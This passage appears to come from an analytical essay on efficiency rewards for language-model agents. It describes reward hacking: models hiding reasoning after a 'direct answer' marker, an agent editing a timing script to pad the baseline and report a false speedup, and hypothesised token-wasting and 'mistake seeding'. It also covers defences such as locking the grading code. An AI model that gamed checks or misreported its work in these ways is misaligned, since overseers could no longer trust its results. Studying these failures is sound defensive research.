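Compared with the first column, the length reward made answers 33 to 59 percent shorter and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Compared with the middle column, which is a better estimate of business as usual, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.3 points and caused 46 percent of the saving for the DeepSeek model, 74 percent for DeepScaleR and only 15 percent for Qwen. The tokens saved were real and nobody inflated a baseline, but using the first column as the baseline overstates how many of them the length reward saved.

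Percentage reductions also make models that were wasteful to begin with look better. The DeepSeek model's answers became 49 percent shorter and DeepScaleR's 33 percent, but DeepScaleR ended up with shorter answers and higher accuracy than the DeepSeek model.

Other experiments found savings without a general loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues shortened a small model's answers by 61 percent on average. Its accuracy rose on two of three mathematics tests and fell by about 1 point on the hardest. A larger model's answers became 45 to 51 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose slightly on all three tests. These figures also use the model before training as the baseline, so part of the saving may have come from ordinary training. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that OTC-PO cut redundant tool calls without sacrificing correct answers.

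Efficiency rewards can also make a model less accurate or less helpful. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was 40.1 percent with the reward for correct answers alone and 31.2 percent with the length reward added. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested a reward for staying under a maximum length, and the answers met the limit but were too short to be helpful. A reward for staying close to a target length worked better. *Learning When to Stop* found that its length penalty could still reduce accuracy while shortening answers, even though the penalty was centred on zero to prevent that.

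Agents can also cut too many tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *CARE-PO* mentions a proposal to keep agents from cutting calls indiscriminately by rewarding individual calls. It also notes that an efficiency reward can give every answer in a group the same score, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

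A fixed baseline would not prevent any of this, because the agent really does use fewer tokens or calls. The designer has to measure quality separately and make it count for more than the saving.

### Costs moved out of the count

A model can also appear to save work by doing it where the reward doesn't count it. Some developers train models to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly, and give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. They count an answer as direct if the model's first token is the marker that ends its reasoning.

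Models learned to produce the marker for a direct answer and then reason anyway. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an early training stage of a model called AutoThink on AIME problems. Answers marked as direct averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9 percent fewer than the 11,976 for answers with open reasoning, but the reward treated them as a large saving.

Gan and colleagues responded by setting a separate length limit on direct answers for each problem. Each limit is twice the average length of the solutions the model writes out after reasoning openly. A correct direct answer within the limit earns 2 points, and any direct answer over the limit loses 2. A correct answer with open reasoning earns 1 point whatever its length. Token use fell by about half compared with the original models, accuracy improved, and fewer than 10 percent of the direct answers contained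 hidden reasoning.

This limit is a baseline that the model can move. If the model gives four answers with open reasoning, each ending in a 400-token solution, the limit is 800 tokens. If one of those solutions grows to 1,200 tokens, the average rises to 600 and the limit to 1,200. A correct direct answer of 1,000 tokens then earns 2 points instead of losing 2. The padded answer still earns its 1 point, so padding doesn't directly reduce its reward. However, it compares less well with the rest of the group, and training would make it slightly less likely. The method is therefore safe for the same reason as the group averages, but it would lose that protection if answers shared their rewards.

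Tool calls and tokens can substitute for each other too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest agents reasoned more before acting and made fewer tool calls, of which over 70 percent succeeded. The study did not test an efficiency reward, and these agents did better work, so the extra reasoning may have been worthwhile. But under a reward based only on tool calls, the whole reduction would count as a saving. If a call costs as much as 500 tokens, an agent that avoids two calls by writing 1,500 extra tokens raises the total cost.

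### An agent that padded the baseline time

In speed optimisation, an agent rewrites a program to make it run faster, and the score is usually

speedup = baseline time ÷ new time.

An AI agent scored on how much it speeds up a program relative to a baseline can raise its score by making the program faster or by making the baseline look slower. The closest documented case of baseline inflation by an AI agent comes from a task of this kind.

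*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measurement without doing what its designer intended. Newer models have since replaced all 13. The agents processed data, searched computer logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged datasets, using a command line and a Python interpreter for up to 15 minutes per task. Their instructions were only to complete the task and did not mention monitoring or cheating. As in many real evaluations, the agents could access some of the grading files.

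Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of up to seven linked steps. Software searched the logs for signs of an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A check of 50 other runs found no missed exploits.

In the baseline case, the agent had to make a matrix multiplication program run four times as fast. It made only a superficial change to the program, then edited the timing script to run fewer repetitions and add 50 milliseconds to the baseline time. The script reported a 5.1-fold speedup, and changes to the benchmark accounted for 4.7 of this. If the two effects multiply, the program itself became about 1.09 times as fast.

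Adding a small constant to the baseline can greatly inflate the apparent speedup when the program is quick. Suppose the program took 13.5 milliseconds before the change and 12.5 afterwards, and that the number of repetitions made no difference. The real speedup is 1.08. Adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline raises the apparent speedup to 63.5 ÷ 12.5, or about 5.1.

This case is reasonable evidence that agents will tamper with a baseline they can edit, but it doesn't show how often they do so. An appendix calls it and five other examples "synthetic reconstructions" of patterns that recurred across runs, while the main text describes the appendix's reasoning excerpts as verbatim. The figures of 5.1 and 4.7 may therefore not come from a single real run. The benchmark's speed tasks also ignore times that the agent reports and measure performance outside the agent's environment, so this trick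 would not have earned a pass there.

The overall exploit rates don't show that either, because they cover every kind of exploit, including copying answers from grading files and inventing results for skipped steps. Tampering of all kinds made up 19 percent of the exploits, and padding a baseline is only one form of tampering. The overall rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 second highest at 11.8 percent. The speed tasks had the highest rates of the four task groups, reaching 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

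DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the same original training as DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of only 0.6 percent. Developers then trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, while V3 learned mainly from examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The comparison is weak evidence about efficiency rewards in particular, because the study gave the agents tasks but did not train them on the results.

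Exploit rates rose when the tasks became harder to complete honestly. On the harder versions, a typical honest success took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks had rates of 1.8 and 1.2 percent on the harder ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent. Neither Claude model's increase is large enough to be reliable on its own, but no model's rate fell.

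Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was efficient or practical. These justifications are more direct evidence of motive than the HFC-23 plants' waste ratios, but weaker evidence than the emails in the paper mill cases, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its behaviour.

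### Locking the evaluator

Thaman also tested four ways of making the environment harder to exploit: restricting access to files, randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, and keeping the grading code where agents could not change it. Together they cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks that agents completed successfully barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Protecting the grading code was the most effective single measure, lowering the exploit rate to 3.8 percent. It would also most directly stop an agent from editing a baseline time. These figures, like the overall rates, cover all types of exploit.

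Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this kind of protection separately. Their agents tried to improve the accuracy of machine-learning programs that assess credit risk, recognize images or judge the sentiment of text. When the scoring code was editable, agents tampered with it in about half of the episodes without being told to. When the researchers instead calculated the score with a clean copy of the code outside the agents' workspace, agents still tried to tamper, but no attempt affected the score. The protection increased median running time by 25 to 31 percent.

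The attempt rate is hard to generalise. The study used two small, old language models and counted any edit to the main scoring script as an attempt, whatever the reason. The rate was the same for both models, and each ran with two agent designs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never. The result for locking is more convincing because it follows from how the protection works. But locking the scoring code did not stop a scripted attacker from training on the test data; preventing that required a separate restriction.

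For a speed task, the equivalent is to keep the original program and its timing out of the agent's reach. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) does roughly this. Agents had two hours to make a language model run faster on one graphics processor, and were scored on the speedup over a fixed baseline, measured on requests they had not seen. An AI judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs for breaking the rules. It looked for tricks such as replacing the model with a smaller one or returning text prepared in advance, which improve the new time without changing the baseline. Another 34 runs failed or did not complete a check that the faster model kept at least 95 percent of its original accuracy. Fixing the baseline did not prevent false measurements or lost quality.

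### Working badly now to improve later

An agent that edits a baseline time changes a record without having to waste anything, much as a customer might tamper with an electricity meter. The paper mills actually bought more electricity, and an agent could similarly use more tokens or run more slowly than necessary while its baseline was being set. Locking the evaluator would not prevent this waste, because the recorded baseline would be accurate.

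No published study appears to have tested whether agents waste tokens or tool calls in early runs to earn a larger efficiency reward in later ones. The experiment by Cho and colleagues comes closest, but it concerned correct answers rather than token or tool use, and both answers came from the same run.

A similar experiment could test efficiency. An agent would do two comparable jobs in one run, using *L*₁ tokens on the first and *L*₂ on the second, with a reward of

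*p* × (*L*₁ − *L*₂) − *c* × (*L*₁ + *L*₂),

where *p* is the payment for each token of improvement and *c* is a charge for every token. An extra token in the first job earns *p* and costs *c*, so padding pays when *p* is greater than *c*, provided that training credits the first job with the whole reward. A second group of agents would have the same reward except that *L*₁ in the first term came from another model. If the first job became longer only in the first group, the agents would have learned to inflate their baseline.

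Mistake seeding is an untested hypothesis from 2026 about how a similar habit could arise without such a reward. Under this hypothesis, a model might learn to make easily corrected mistakes so that it can earn approval for correcting them later in the conversation. Ordinary training would not directly encourage the mistakes, because it usually rewards only the latest reply. The hypothesis therefore depends on a slower process around the training. For example, a developer might have the model write conversations, discard the poor replies and train the next version on the rest. If the model made small mistakes, the new conversations would contain many errors, and replies that corrected them would be more likely to be kept.

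A simple calculation suggests that the habit of making and then correcting mistakes would have to be common before it could spread. Suppose the developer keeps 90 percent of replies from a careful model. From a model with the habit, the developer keeps 75 percent of replies when there is no mistake to correct and 100 percent when there is. If a share *s* of conversations contain a mistake to correct, the second model's average is 75 + 25*s* percent, which exceeds 90 only when *s* is above 0.6. If mistakes come only from the habit, it dies out unless it already accounts for more than 60 percent of replies. These numbers are invented, but the obstacle is general. The habit has no advantage if the careful model is just as good at correcting the mistakes it meets.

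The same kind of selection could favour wasteful models. Suppose a developer compares each new model's token use with its predecessor's and continues with whichever line of models shows the largest percentage reduction. A line that goes from 10,000 tokens to 4,000 would beat one that goes from 4,000 to 3,000, although the second ends up using fewer tokens. The developer would be selecting for high initial token use, even if no model had padded an answer on purpose.
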